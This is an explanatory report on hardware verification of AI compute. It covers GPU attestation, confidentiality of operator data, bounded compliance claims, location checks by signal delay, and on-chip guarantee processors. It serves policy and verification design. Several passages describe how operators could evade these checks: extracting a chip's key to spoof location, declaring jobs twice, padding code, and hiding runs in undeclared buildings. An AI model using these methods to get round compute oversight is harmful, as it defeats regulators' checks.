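# Confidentiality in hardware verification of AI compute: what the evidence reveals, who may query it, and how disputes are settled

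## How hardware evidence works and what operators want to keep secret

Data centers train and run large AI models on specialized chips called accelerators, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). In hardware verification of AI compute, these chips and the equipment around them produce signed evidence of what they are, where they are and how their owner uses them, so that an outsider can check the owner's claims. Interest in the idea comes from rules that tie duties to computing power. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, cited by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, required developers to report any system above 10^26 operations until the White House revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026),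 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared these two regimes with the United Kingdom's voluntary one and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

Evidence good enough to check a claim usually reveals more than the claim itself. A full record of a data center's chips shows how much capacity the operator (the organization that runs the data center) has, which tenants rent it, how heavily it is used, how the machines connect and when large training runs happen. Whether operators and states will accept hardware verification depends largely on how much of this information has to leave the data center and who sees it.

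### One attestation from start to finish

In attestation, a device produces evidence about itself and someone else checks it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this process for NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Much of the system is proprietary, so they intercepted the traffic between the chip and its drivers.

A hardware check starts with a nonce, a random number that the device could not have predicted. The party checking the device's state sends the nonce, and the device has to include it in its signed answer. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI confidentially on processors and GPUs, the relying party (whoever will act on the answer) sends the nonce itself. A matching nonce shows that the device signed its answer after the nonce was sent, so an operator cannot reuse an old report, such as one from a machine it has since sold.

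The device then reports its measurements. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware or configuration changes. The H100's report holds 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

The chip then signs the report. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret into each chip. When the chip starts, it derives a signing key from that secret and measurements of its early firmware, so a chip that boots different firmware ends up with a different key.

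A signature is only as trustworthy as the link between its key and a real chip. Certificates, which are signed statements of who or what a key belongs to, provide that link. The H100 has a chain of five. The device's permanent identity key signs the certificate for the signing key, an NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the certificate for the identity key, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier, the program or body that does the checking, tests each signature and checks with an NVIDIA service that every certificate is still valid. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. On the H100, the verifier does all this before it requests the report, but the order can differ elsewhere.

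The checks so far establish only that a genuine chip signed the hashes. To check the hashes themselves, the verifier needs reference values, which are the hashes that approved firmware should produce. It reads the version identifiers in the report, fetches the matching signed lists from NVIDIA and compares them record by record. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state. The cause may be tampering or an update that hasn't been listed yet.

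The last step produces a result that includes details about the GPU as well as a pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields: the overall pass or fail, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model, an identifier unique to the device, whether debugging is on, and optionally identifiers for the links between the GPU and its network switches.

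### Who plays which part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives general names to the participants in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. People use the document for its vocabulary, though it is not a standard and prescribes no message format. The device is the attester. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy that its owner sets, and the relying party reads the result and applies its own policy.

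One organization can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both endorser and reference value provider for its network cards and switches. NVIDIA also holds both roles for its GPUs, because it issues their certificates and reference lists. A page on the IETF's wiki shows the catalogue, with separate entries for individual driver and firmware releases. NVIDIA also runs a remote attestation service that verifies the evidence. A regulator that accepted results from that service would be trusting one company for the keys, the reference values and the judgment, so disputes over reference values need their own procedure.

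Sources differ on who acts on a verification result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an industry body's account aimed at cloud computing, has the verifier itself grant or withhold privileges. Birkholz and colleagues leave that decision to the relying party. Their approach looks better for a regulatory scheme, because the authority that can fine an operator can then do its job without holding the raw evidence.

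### Two routes for a result

On the passport route, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. The relying party doesn't need the underlying evidence, just as a border officer reads a passport without asking for the birth certificate behind it. The operator can store the result and show it to several relying parties, but they depend on the operator to provide a recent one. To check recency without synchronized clocks, the verifier sends one nonce for the evidence, and the relying party sends another when the operator presents the result.

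On the background-check route, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer checks a degree with the university. The verifier generates the nonce at the relying party's request, and the relying party passes it to the device. The relying party should forward the evidence without reading it, but encryption is an extra step, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that this route may expose sensitive evidence to relying parties. A designer who wants to keep raw evidence from the regulator has to make the device encrypt it for the verifier.

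| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sees | Raw evidence; it need not learn who will read the result | Raw evidence, and which relying party is asking |
| Relying party sees | The result | The result, plus the raw evidence unless the device encrypts it for the verifier |
| Operator sees | Its own evidence and the result | Its own evidence, and the result only if the relying party shares it |

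The bottom right cell matters more in regulation than in ordinary computer security: an operator that never sees a failed result cannot contest it.

On both routes the verifier reads everything, and sometimes there is more than one verifier. NVIDIA states in the privacy notice for its remote service that it collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and that it deletes them once it no longer needs them to run, secure and debug the service. Intel offers a competing verifier, but for NVIDIA GPUs it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and waits for the answer. Choosing Intel therefore doesn't keep an operator's inventory from NVIDIA, and the operator gets no result when NVIDIA's service is down.

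A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but the measurement being signed may be older. A device may sign today a value that it computed when it last started up, and accelerators in the middle of a months-long training run may not restart often.

### Trusted execution environments

A program in a trusted execution environment can read the raw evidence, so no person or organization needs unrestricted access to it. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware keeps the area's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The machine's operating system never holds the keys. The hardware also signs a measurement of the program inside, so an outsider can check which program it is before trusting it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on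 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a recent NVIDIA generation extends this protection from the main processor to the GPU, including the connection between them, and to the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation succeeds.

Tenants use these environments to hide models and data from the operator, but in verification they can also protect the operator's secrets. The operator sends its evidence only after checking that a sealed verifier runs the agreed program, which outputs the agreed result and nothing else. Birkholz and colleagues provide for this reversal, in which the verifier attests first. The protection still depends on what the program does. NVIDIA's remote service, for example, runs in an attested environment but collects the identifiers listed in its privacy notice.

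The protected hardware also leaks some information. Gu and colleagues watched the traffic between a protected virtual machine and an H100 and found that the commands were encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata was not. The largest memory transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The security model they tested against excludes an attacker who opens the chip to probe its internals. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, but much less so when the party under suspicion owns the chips and may be a state.

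### An operator with two sites

A hypothetical operator has 16,384 accelerators at a site named North and 8,192 at a site named South. Each accelerator can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that peak. Three tenants share the two sites. A rule requires notice of any training run above 10^26 operations.

The number of operations in a run is the number of accelerators multiplied by the peak rate of each, the fraction of peak achieved, and the time. North performs 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.6 × 10^18, operations a second, so it reaches 10^26 operations in about 177 days. The same run would take about 118 days with both sites working on it and about 353 days at South alone.

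Anyone who knows the total and three of the four quantities can calculate the fourth. A regulator that knew only the number and model of the chips at North could conclude that no run there can exceed the threshold in under 71 days, since that is how long it would take at peak performance. To conclude more, it would need to know utilization, which operators want to keep secret.

The rule also applies to individual training runs rather than whole sites. If the three tenants each trained a separate model on a third of the capacity, the two sites together would pass 10^26 operations in 118 days, but no single run would pass it for 353 days. To distinguish that case from a breach, a verifier would need to know which work belongs to the same run as well as the total, and this could reveal information about the operator's customers. A registry of large clusters would not help either. According to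 Ansari, the former American order applied to clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, and this operator's two sites peak at a quarter of that.

### The questions governance puts to hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven call for a registry of chip locations, five call for reports of compute usage, five would restrict the bandwidth or latency of connections, and four rely on verification mechanisms built into the chip. Seven questions underlie these demands.

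| Question | For the two-site operator | What hardware evidence offers now |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this a genuine chip, and which one? | A firm answer, from the built-in key and certificates |
| Location | Is it at North? | No answer from attestation alone |
| Number | Are there 16,384 there? | A count of the chips that respond |
| Configuration | Does it run approved firmware? | A firm answer, if the parties agree on reference values |
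| Interconnection | Which chips work as one cluster? | A partial answer, from optional link identifiers |
| Workload | Is it training a model or serving one? | Activity counters and statistical classifiers |
| Total training compute | Has a run passed 10^26? | No tamper-resistant meter |

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation establishes identity and firmware but not the machine's physical location. Cloud operators know where a chip is because they tracked its delivery and installation, so a regulator has to rely on the operator's own records for location.

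Counting has a different weakness, since a chip in an undeclared building sends no evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. Attestation helps only with the first task. The gap is substantial. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company.

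For workload and total compute, the evidence consists of telemetry, a running record of activity. The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) objects that they sit on hardware the operator controls. Classifiers that use such signals have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a purpose-built meter, and that the meter would take another four years to spread widely enough.

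Hardware evidence is most reliable on the questions that matter least to a 10^26 rule. The deciding factor is total training compute, and measuring it depends on telemetry. Telemetry is the easiest evidence for an operator to falsify, and it also reveals the most about the operator's business.

### Commercial, security and national secrets

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". That emphasis suits a scheme that inspects models. Hardware evidence mostly exposes other kinds of information, and different parties would exploit each kind.

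Operators' commercial secrets are their capacity, customers, utilization and schedule. Cloud providers already hold records of chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw for billing, but they fear those records reaching a rival. If utilization at North jumps and stays level for months, a competitor can guess that one tenant has begun a large training run, estimate the size of the model and time its own release to compete. Tenants would object too, and they may have had no say in the scheme.

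Security secrets are firmware versions, physical and network layout, and known weaknesses. Birkholz and colleagues note that knowing which devices run weak firmware helps an attacker choose targets. They also recommend care with reference values and appraisal policies, which can reveal defenses. A single full check of the two sites, with reports like the H100's, would yield 24,576 reports and about 1.6 million hashes. An attacker could use the version numbers alone to identify machines that have missed an update.

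One operator's device count is business information, but a government has reason to keep the combined counts and locations of every operator in the country secret, because together they amount to a strategic inventory and a list of targets. The share of capacity that a defense ministry rents may be even more sensitive. Baker and colleagues argue that rival states will accept limits only if they can verify each other's compliance, but warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information and centralize power. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that a government could use the same mechanisms against its own citizens.

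A single fact, such as the number of chips at North, can belong to all three categories. How long a fact stays sensitive depends on who reads it. Competitors lose interest in a training schedule once the model is on sale, and a firmware weakness stops mattering once the operator patches it. But a foreign military planner can use a data center's location for as long as the building stands.

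## Choosing the claim: what information has to leave the facility

A regulator enforcing the 10^26 rule has to decide only whether an operator failed to give notice of a training run that required it. It can do so without knowing how busy North was in March or which tenant was training what. The designer should therefore start from that decision and write a bounded claim, a statement whose content, precision, period and audience the parties fix before any device produces evidence. Information outside the claim can stay in the facility, although someone or something still has to examine it there.

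### Content, precision, period and audience

To show how much compute it uses, an operator has to hand over a utilization record. Asking whether any run at North or South has passed 10^26 operations serves the rule just as well and reveals far less, because the operator only has to answer yes or no.

A regulator can often accept a less precise figure than it would first ask for. If the operator reports only that North has at most 20,000 accelerators, instead of disclosing the real count of 16,384, the shortest possible time for a run above the threshold falls from 71 days to 58. The regulator then has to check 13 days sooner. Rounding stops working when the true value is close to a legal limit, because the rounded figure can't show whether the value is above or below it.

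A claim is useless if it covers a period too short for any run to reach the threshold. North performs about 5.1 × 10^25 operations in a 90-day quarter. A run that began there on January 1 would pass the threshold in late June, yet "no run performed 10^26 operations this quarter" would be true in every quarter. The claim has to cover the whole run, so something inside the facility must keep a running total from one report to the next. The total can stay inside the facility, and the operator can hand over a commitment to it, a short cryptographic value that fixes the number without revealing it, so that nobody can lower the number later without detection.

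Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring that you own compute and declaring how you use it. Declarations of use would contain algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a rival could profit from directly. Declarations of ownership are less valuable to a thief, though a military planner could use them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An operator might give an inventory claim to a treaty body but refuse to publish it.

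With all four limits in place, the two-site operator's claim might read: "As of March 31, no training run on the accelerators registered at North and South has used more than 10^26 operations since it began. This statement is for the national regulator only."

### The smallest claim for each policy question

| Policy question | Smallest sufficient claim | Data needed to support it | Data that can stay inside |
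|---|---|---|---|
| Location: has an exported chip reached a prohibited country? | "On March 31 this device was outside country X" | Signed replies to timed challenges; positions of the servers that sent them | Street address, position in the building, workload |
| Inventory: does the site hold what the operator declared? | "North has at most 20,000 accelerators of this model" | One signed reply per device; a physical check for devices that stay silent | Serial numbers, exact count, tenants |
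| Firmware: do the devices run approved code? | "At least 99% of devices matched the approved list on March 31" | Firmware hashes and reference values | Version numbers, configurations, which devices failed |
| Interconnection: could these chips train one large model together? | "No group of more than 128 chips at South has a fast link to the outside" | Cabling, switch settings, measured bandwidth | The network map within each group |
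| Training compute: has a run passed 10^26 operations? | "No run has passed 10^26 operations since it began" | Operations per run; which devices worked on it and when | Running totals, utilization, model, data, code |
| Has the operator left a large run unreported? | "Declared work explains at least 95% of chip-hours", plus a check for undeclared chips | Total chip-hours, declared workloads, custody records for chips | Everything about the declared work except whether it passed |

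The threshold determines the tolerances in the table. If the firmware claim required every device to match, one machine that had missed an update would cause the whole operator to fail the check. A 1% allowance covers about 245 of the operator's 24,576 chips. Those chips would need about 13 years at peak performance to reach 10^26 operations, so a regulator concerned only with large runs can ignore them, but one worried about model theft could not, since a single compromised machine may be enough to steal a model.

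The interconnection claim discloses little because it limits what the chips can do together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links can carry a finished model's text output, but not the gradients, which are the adjustments that chips exchange while they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the links, but they would not need to see any code. South would become 64 such groups, and the regulator could discount it as a site for large training runs without learning its utilization or its tenants. The operator would lose the use of South for those runs. Better methods of training over slow links would also weaken the claim. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted connections between components as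 another way to establish which accelerators belong to a cluster.

Baker and colleagues use compute accounting to check that an operator left no large run unreported. The verifier relies on meters on the servers' power supply to establish how many chip-hours the site used (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). It subtracts the chip-hours that declared work explains and checks that the remainder is too small for a violation. It also re-runs random segments of the declared work to see whether they give the declared results. With 5% of its capacity, the two-site operator would need 942 days at peak to reach 10^26 operations, so a regulator that repeats the check every year can accept that remainder without knowing the exact percentage.

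### Location by signal delay

Attestation alone can't show that a chip is at North, but a signal's travel time can show the maximum distance to the chip. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explained the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the landmark measures the round-trip time.

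Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The device can be no farther from the landmark than the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the device within about 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal went by fiber, and within about 1,500 km if it traveled at the vacuum speed. Microwave links carry signals through air at nearly the vacuum speed, so a verifier that expects cheating should use the larger figure.

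Either figure is only an upper limit on distance, because cables bend, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 to 150 km, so even without deliberate delay, a chip 400 km away may look as if it could be 1,000 km away. An operator can add delay but can't remove the time the signal takes to travel. A short round trip therefore proves that the responding key is near, but a long one doesn't show where the key is.

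Transformer's example is a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds, which means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore, about 300 km away, and much of Sumatra are also well within that distance. Mainland China, however, is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point, so the chip cannot be there. That is sufficient for a rule that only bars the chip from mainland China, and any round trip under about 13 milliseconds would do.

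A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could rule out Singapore only if the chip replied within about 2 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for signing and routing. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. But no realistic measurement would distinguish a data center in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore. It is often possible to prove that a chip is outside country X but not that it is inside country Y, so a drafter should prefer the "outside" claim when the policy allows.

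The method locates the chip's key, which may no longer be in the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem because an attacker who extracted the key could answer the landmark from a computer next to it while the chip worked elsewhere.

Besides a distance, each exchange gives the landmark the device's identity and network address, and shows that the device was on and reachable at that moment. Transformer reports that the method does not reveal exact locations or expose the data that the chips process, which is true of a single circle 1,000 km in radius. But the plan is to put landmarks near major data centers, and overlapping circles from nearby landmarks could locate the device much more precisely than the claim requires. The verifier should pass on only the country-level answer and discard the timings when any period for disputes ends, though repeated answers would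 still reveal more than a single one.

IAPS estimates that the location-checking system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and could be introduced in as little as six months. Critics say major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but the method may not need any, since the H100 already holds a suitable key. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks without prescribing this method.

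Inspection is an alternative that needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centers now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The inspectors would then know the address, the layout and the exact count, whereas a signed reply may reveal only the general area.

### Where raw evidence becomes a claim

For most claims in the table, something has to read sensitive records before anyone can sign a short answer. Designers can have that reading done in any of five places.

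| Where it happens | What leaves the site | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verifier | All the raw evidence | The verifier, to judge honestly and keep secrets |
| Attested program on site | The result, with a signature that identifies the program | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result, a commitment to the data and a proof | Whoever supplied the input data |
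| Guarantee processor beside the chip | The result, signed by the processor | The makers of the processor and its enclosure |
| Inspectors on site | Their finding, and whatever they remember | The inspectors and the instruments they read |

An **outside verifier** is the cheapest arrangement, and NVIDIA's remote service already checks identity and firmware this way. Few operators would send model weights to such a service. For that purpose, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small computing center that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, and the operator controls everything that leaves. The operator's staff supervise the screens, search people leaving for storage devices and may enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a few bits come out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack,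 Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar facility called a mutually verified data center. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say trusted clusters have yet to be built.

**Attested program on site.** A trusted execution environment at the data center can host the verifier, and the software pattern is already in commercial use. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) examines designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil in which a user's device checks the attestation before it sends any data. She thinks the biggest gap is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after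 production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An operator can adopt this approach now at little extra cost if the other party is a domestic regulator that trusts the chip maker, but it isn't ready for use between rival states.

A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing about the data behind it. The operator commits to its chips' activity records, runs the agreed calculation and sends the result with a proof that it calculated correctly, so nobody has to trust the computer that did the work. Gloria Z reports that proving which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, which makes the method impractical for months of training. Adding up activity records from 24,576 chips takes far less computation, so even a thousandfold slowdown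 would hardly matter. Proofs therefore suit inventory and threshold claims better than claims about models. But if a chip's counter reads too low, the proof will confirm the wrong total. Software for such proofs exists, but accelerators still lack the tamper-resistant meter that would give it reliable input.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, does the checking right next to the accelerator. In *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its two components. The guarantee processor is a small computer with an open-source design that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the most robust version, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data moving in and out of the accelerator, so the parties don't have to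 trust the data the accelerator reports about its own work. Guarantee processors can also communicate over encrypted links, so they can total the work done in a run that uses thousands of chips.

An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for claims about past work. Promises about future work require an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, because otherwise the operator could remove the processor and keep computing.

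Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable cost would be 1–2% on top of a data center's normal cost, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% with high-level political support. These are design targets, and nobody has yet measured them on a finished product. Time is the bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer built the processor into its new accelerators, 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass before those chips displaced older ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that started in October 2026 would get there between mid-2030 and late 2034, long after the 2027 deployment they wanted. An add-on, such as a modified network card, would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years. But an attacker could separate an add-on from the accelerator more easily than a built-in processor.

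The parties then have to trust whoever makes the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply one, with the device locking if the two disagree. They also propose detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If testers sample one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For a batch the size of South, 8,192 devices, the chance is above 99.9%. Sampling therefore works well against anyone who needs thousands of chips, provided the tests can identify a compromised device.

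Inspectors can read meters and logs on site, in the operator's presence, and take away only a finding. Baker and colleagues borrow this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read device logs under the facility owner's supervision. Sometimes there is so much evidence that it has to be processed on site. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, for example, would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Visits to count chips could begin now, though they would require staff time and access. Inspectors who investigate workloads are a greater risk to confidentiality, because they need intermediate results to decide what to test next. Baker and colleagues would limit how much these inspectors see, and mention AI auditors as an alternative because the parties could wipe their memory afterwards.

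### What the main proposals would disclose

All four groups want very little information to leave the facility, but they differ over how much the operator must first hand over for checking. Baker and colleagues ask for the most. Their operators declare model weights, training and usage data, code, intermediate results and utilization, but only to a trusted cluster or an attested program that returns little more than a verdict. Harack and colleagues would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and leave the private computations to the mutually verified data center. Petrie and Aarne want automated checks beside the accelerator, so that auditors never need the details of a model. Scher and Thiergart's options include a registry of chip activities with partial re-runs, temporary access to code so that the verifier can learn to classify workloads, and bandwidth limits that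 require no access to code.

They also disagree about how soon this could work. Scher and Thiergart believe that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may have to cover intelligence agencies and armed forces, which would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine their workloads. For a commercial operator and its own national regulator, Scher and Thiergart's approach seems the better guide.

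Proposals also disagree about which sites must disclose anything. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operators with thousands of high-end chips, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. Harack and colleagues would include small sites because they assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart share this concern and give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could contribute to a large run. On that view, even South, with 8,192 chips, could not claim to be small enough for an exemption. A lower threshold keeps developers from avoiding disclosure by splitting training across small sites, but it brings many more businesses into the scheme.

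Agreement among the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. Aarne, Scher and Miles Brundage all co-wrote the paper by Harack and colleagues, and Brundage also worked with Baker. None of the groups had a full system to test.

### True claims that miss the violation

The main objection to narrow claims is that they can be true and still useless. If the operator has a third building with as many chips as South, a run there could reach 10^26 operations in 353 days without making any statement about North or South false. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the route with the least risk of detection. Better accounting at North would only give a cheat more reason to use the third building.

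Scher and Thiergart would look for chips because few companies make advanced ones, which makes the supply chain comparatively easy to monitor. A covert data center may be hard to spot, and a developer could split a run across several. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. It would include chips without guarantee processors, which someone could otherwise stockpile legally and then use for a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. The 4.5 million that Epoch AI couldn't trace to an owner would fill more than 180 operations the size of this one, although a chip missing from public records isn't necessarily hidden from its government.

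Tracking chips can also reveal information that a narrow claim would keep private. An operator may tell its regulator only that North has at most 20,000 accelerators, but a complete register would contain the exact number and probably the serial numbers. Random sampling reduces this disclosure, as does limiting the register to ownership, which Baker and colleagues consider less sensitive than use. Still, a designer can't judge how much the operator's claim reveals without including what the supply-chain check reveals.

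A cheat could also stay just under the limit of each check by splitting a run between the third building and the unexplained chip-hours at North. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. Here, each check's limit would be 5 × 10^25 operations.

The program that computes the claim may also be wrong, which can weaken both security and confidentiality. As Gloria Z explains, attestation shows which program ran but not whether the program does what its users want. In compute accounting, for example, the program has to assume how efficiently the chips ran to work out how many chip-hours the declared work needed. If it assumes 40% of peak but the operator's engineers have reached 50% without reporting it, the declared work takes only four-fifths of the time, and the remaining fifth across both sites is enough for a hidden 10^26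 run in about 471 days. If the program assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours look unexplained, and it would have to disclose more about how it runs its workloads to clear itself.

According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on workload, hardware and implementation. They would base the assumed utilization on the best results for similar work and, if necessary, help the operator achieve those results.

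Operators could also deceive a program that is otherwise correct. Baker and colleagues describe an operator that declares the same job twice, or adds pointless calculations to its declared code without running them, to account for time it spent on something else. Training code could also load finished weights from a file disguised as data. Their countermeasures include searching for duplicates, checking the structure of the code and requiring intermediate results that the verifier can reproduce. They concede that new attacks may get past these checks.

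Publishing the program lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also shows a cheater what to avoid. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to open some parts to public review and keep others confidential. An operator can more easily tolerate a secret test if it outputs only a single pass or fail, because that result can carry little other information out of the facility.

Neither problem is a reason to demand all the raw evidence. Complete telemetry from North and South would not cover a third building, and someone would still need a correct program to interpret it. The claim should instead make its limits clear. If it read "No run on the registered accelerators passed 10^26 operations, according to version 3 of the counting program" rather than "the operator complied", the regulator would know which register and which program to check before relying on the answer.

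## Measuring what the results still reveal about utilization and topology

How much a result reveals depends on what its reader already knows. The statement "No run has used more than 10^26 operations" reveals very little on its own, but the operator will repeat some version of it for years, along with other statements about the same buildings, and competitors will read them all alongside satellite images and building permits.

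### A before-and-after test

The test needs one secret and one reader, such as North's utilization and a rival cloud company. The designer estimates the range in which a well-informed rival would already place the secret, then the range left after the rival sees the result. If the second range is no narrower, the result is safe to release. Otherwise, the designer has to judge whether the rival could use the difference. The "result" means everything the reader receives, including the date of the answer, any refusal to answer, and all earlier answers.

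One way to run the test is to simulate North twice, once with a tenant renting 2,000 accelerators and once with those accelerators idle. The designer runs both versions through a year of the proposed scheme and compares the outputs. If the outputs are identical, nobody can learn from the scheme whether the tenant exists. If they differ, the designer can see which answer caused the leak and on what day.

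### What outsiders can already see

Capacity is the hardest thing to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group built its public database of AI data centers. Analysts use satellite images to count the cooling units and fans outside the buildings, convert them into cooling capacity, and from that estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Permits for backup generators give a second estimate. To get from power to chips, the analysts look at which chips the company had recently bought. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some are badly wrong, such as its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which came out at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had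 mistaken one type of cooling for another.

The same arithmetic applies to North. An eight-GPU H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. If North's accelerators resemble H100s, the site's computers need about 24 megawatts. A rival that knew the chip model and estimated the power to within a factor of 1.4 would put the count between 11,700 and 22,900. The inventory claim from the previous section, "at most 20,000 accelerators", only lowers the upper limit of that range to 20,000.

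North might not be in the database, because Epoch AI estimates that the database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range 30% to 79%) and says many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. A rival could still apply the published method to any address it knew, or pay someone else to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model that also uses satellite images.

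Outsiders know much less about what happens inside a data center. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes leaves it unclear who uses it and how much of it each customer has. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence work can show the broad shape of another state's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what it computes. A confidentiality scheme should therefore focus more on protecting information about utilization, tenants, schedules and internal networks than on hiding the size of the building.

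### Power readings

Even hourly power readings can reveal the start of a long training run, much as a utilization record would. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady industrial load that keeps thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days or months. The load from inference, or running a finished model for its users, rises and falls unpredictably with demand. The local utility already meters the site, so it may be able to see when a long run starts regardless of the verification scheme.

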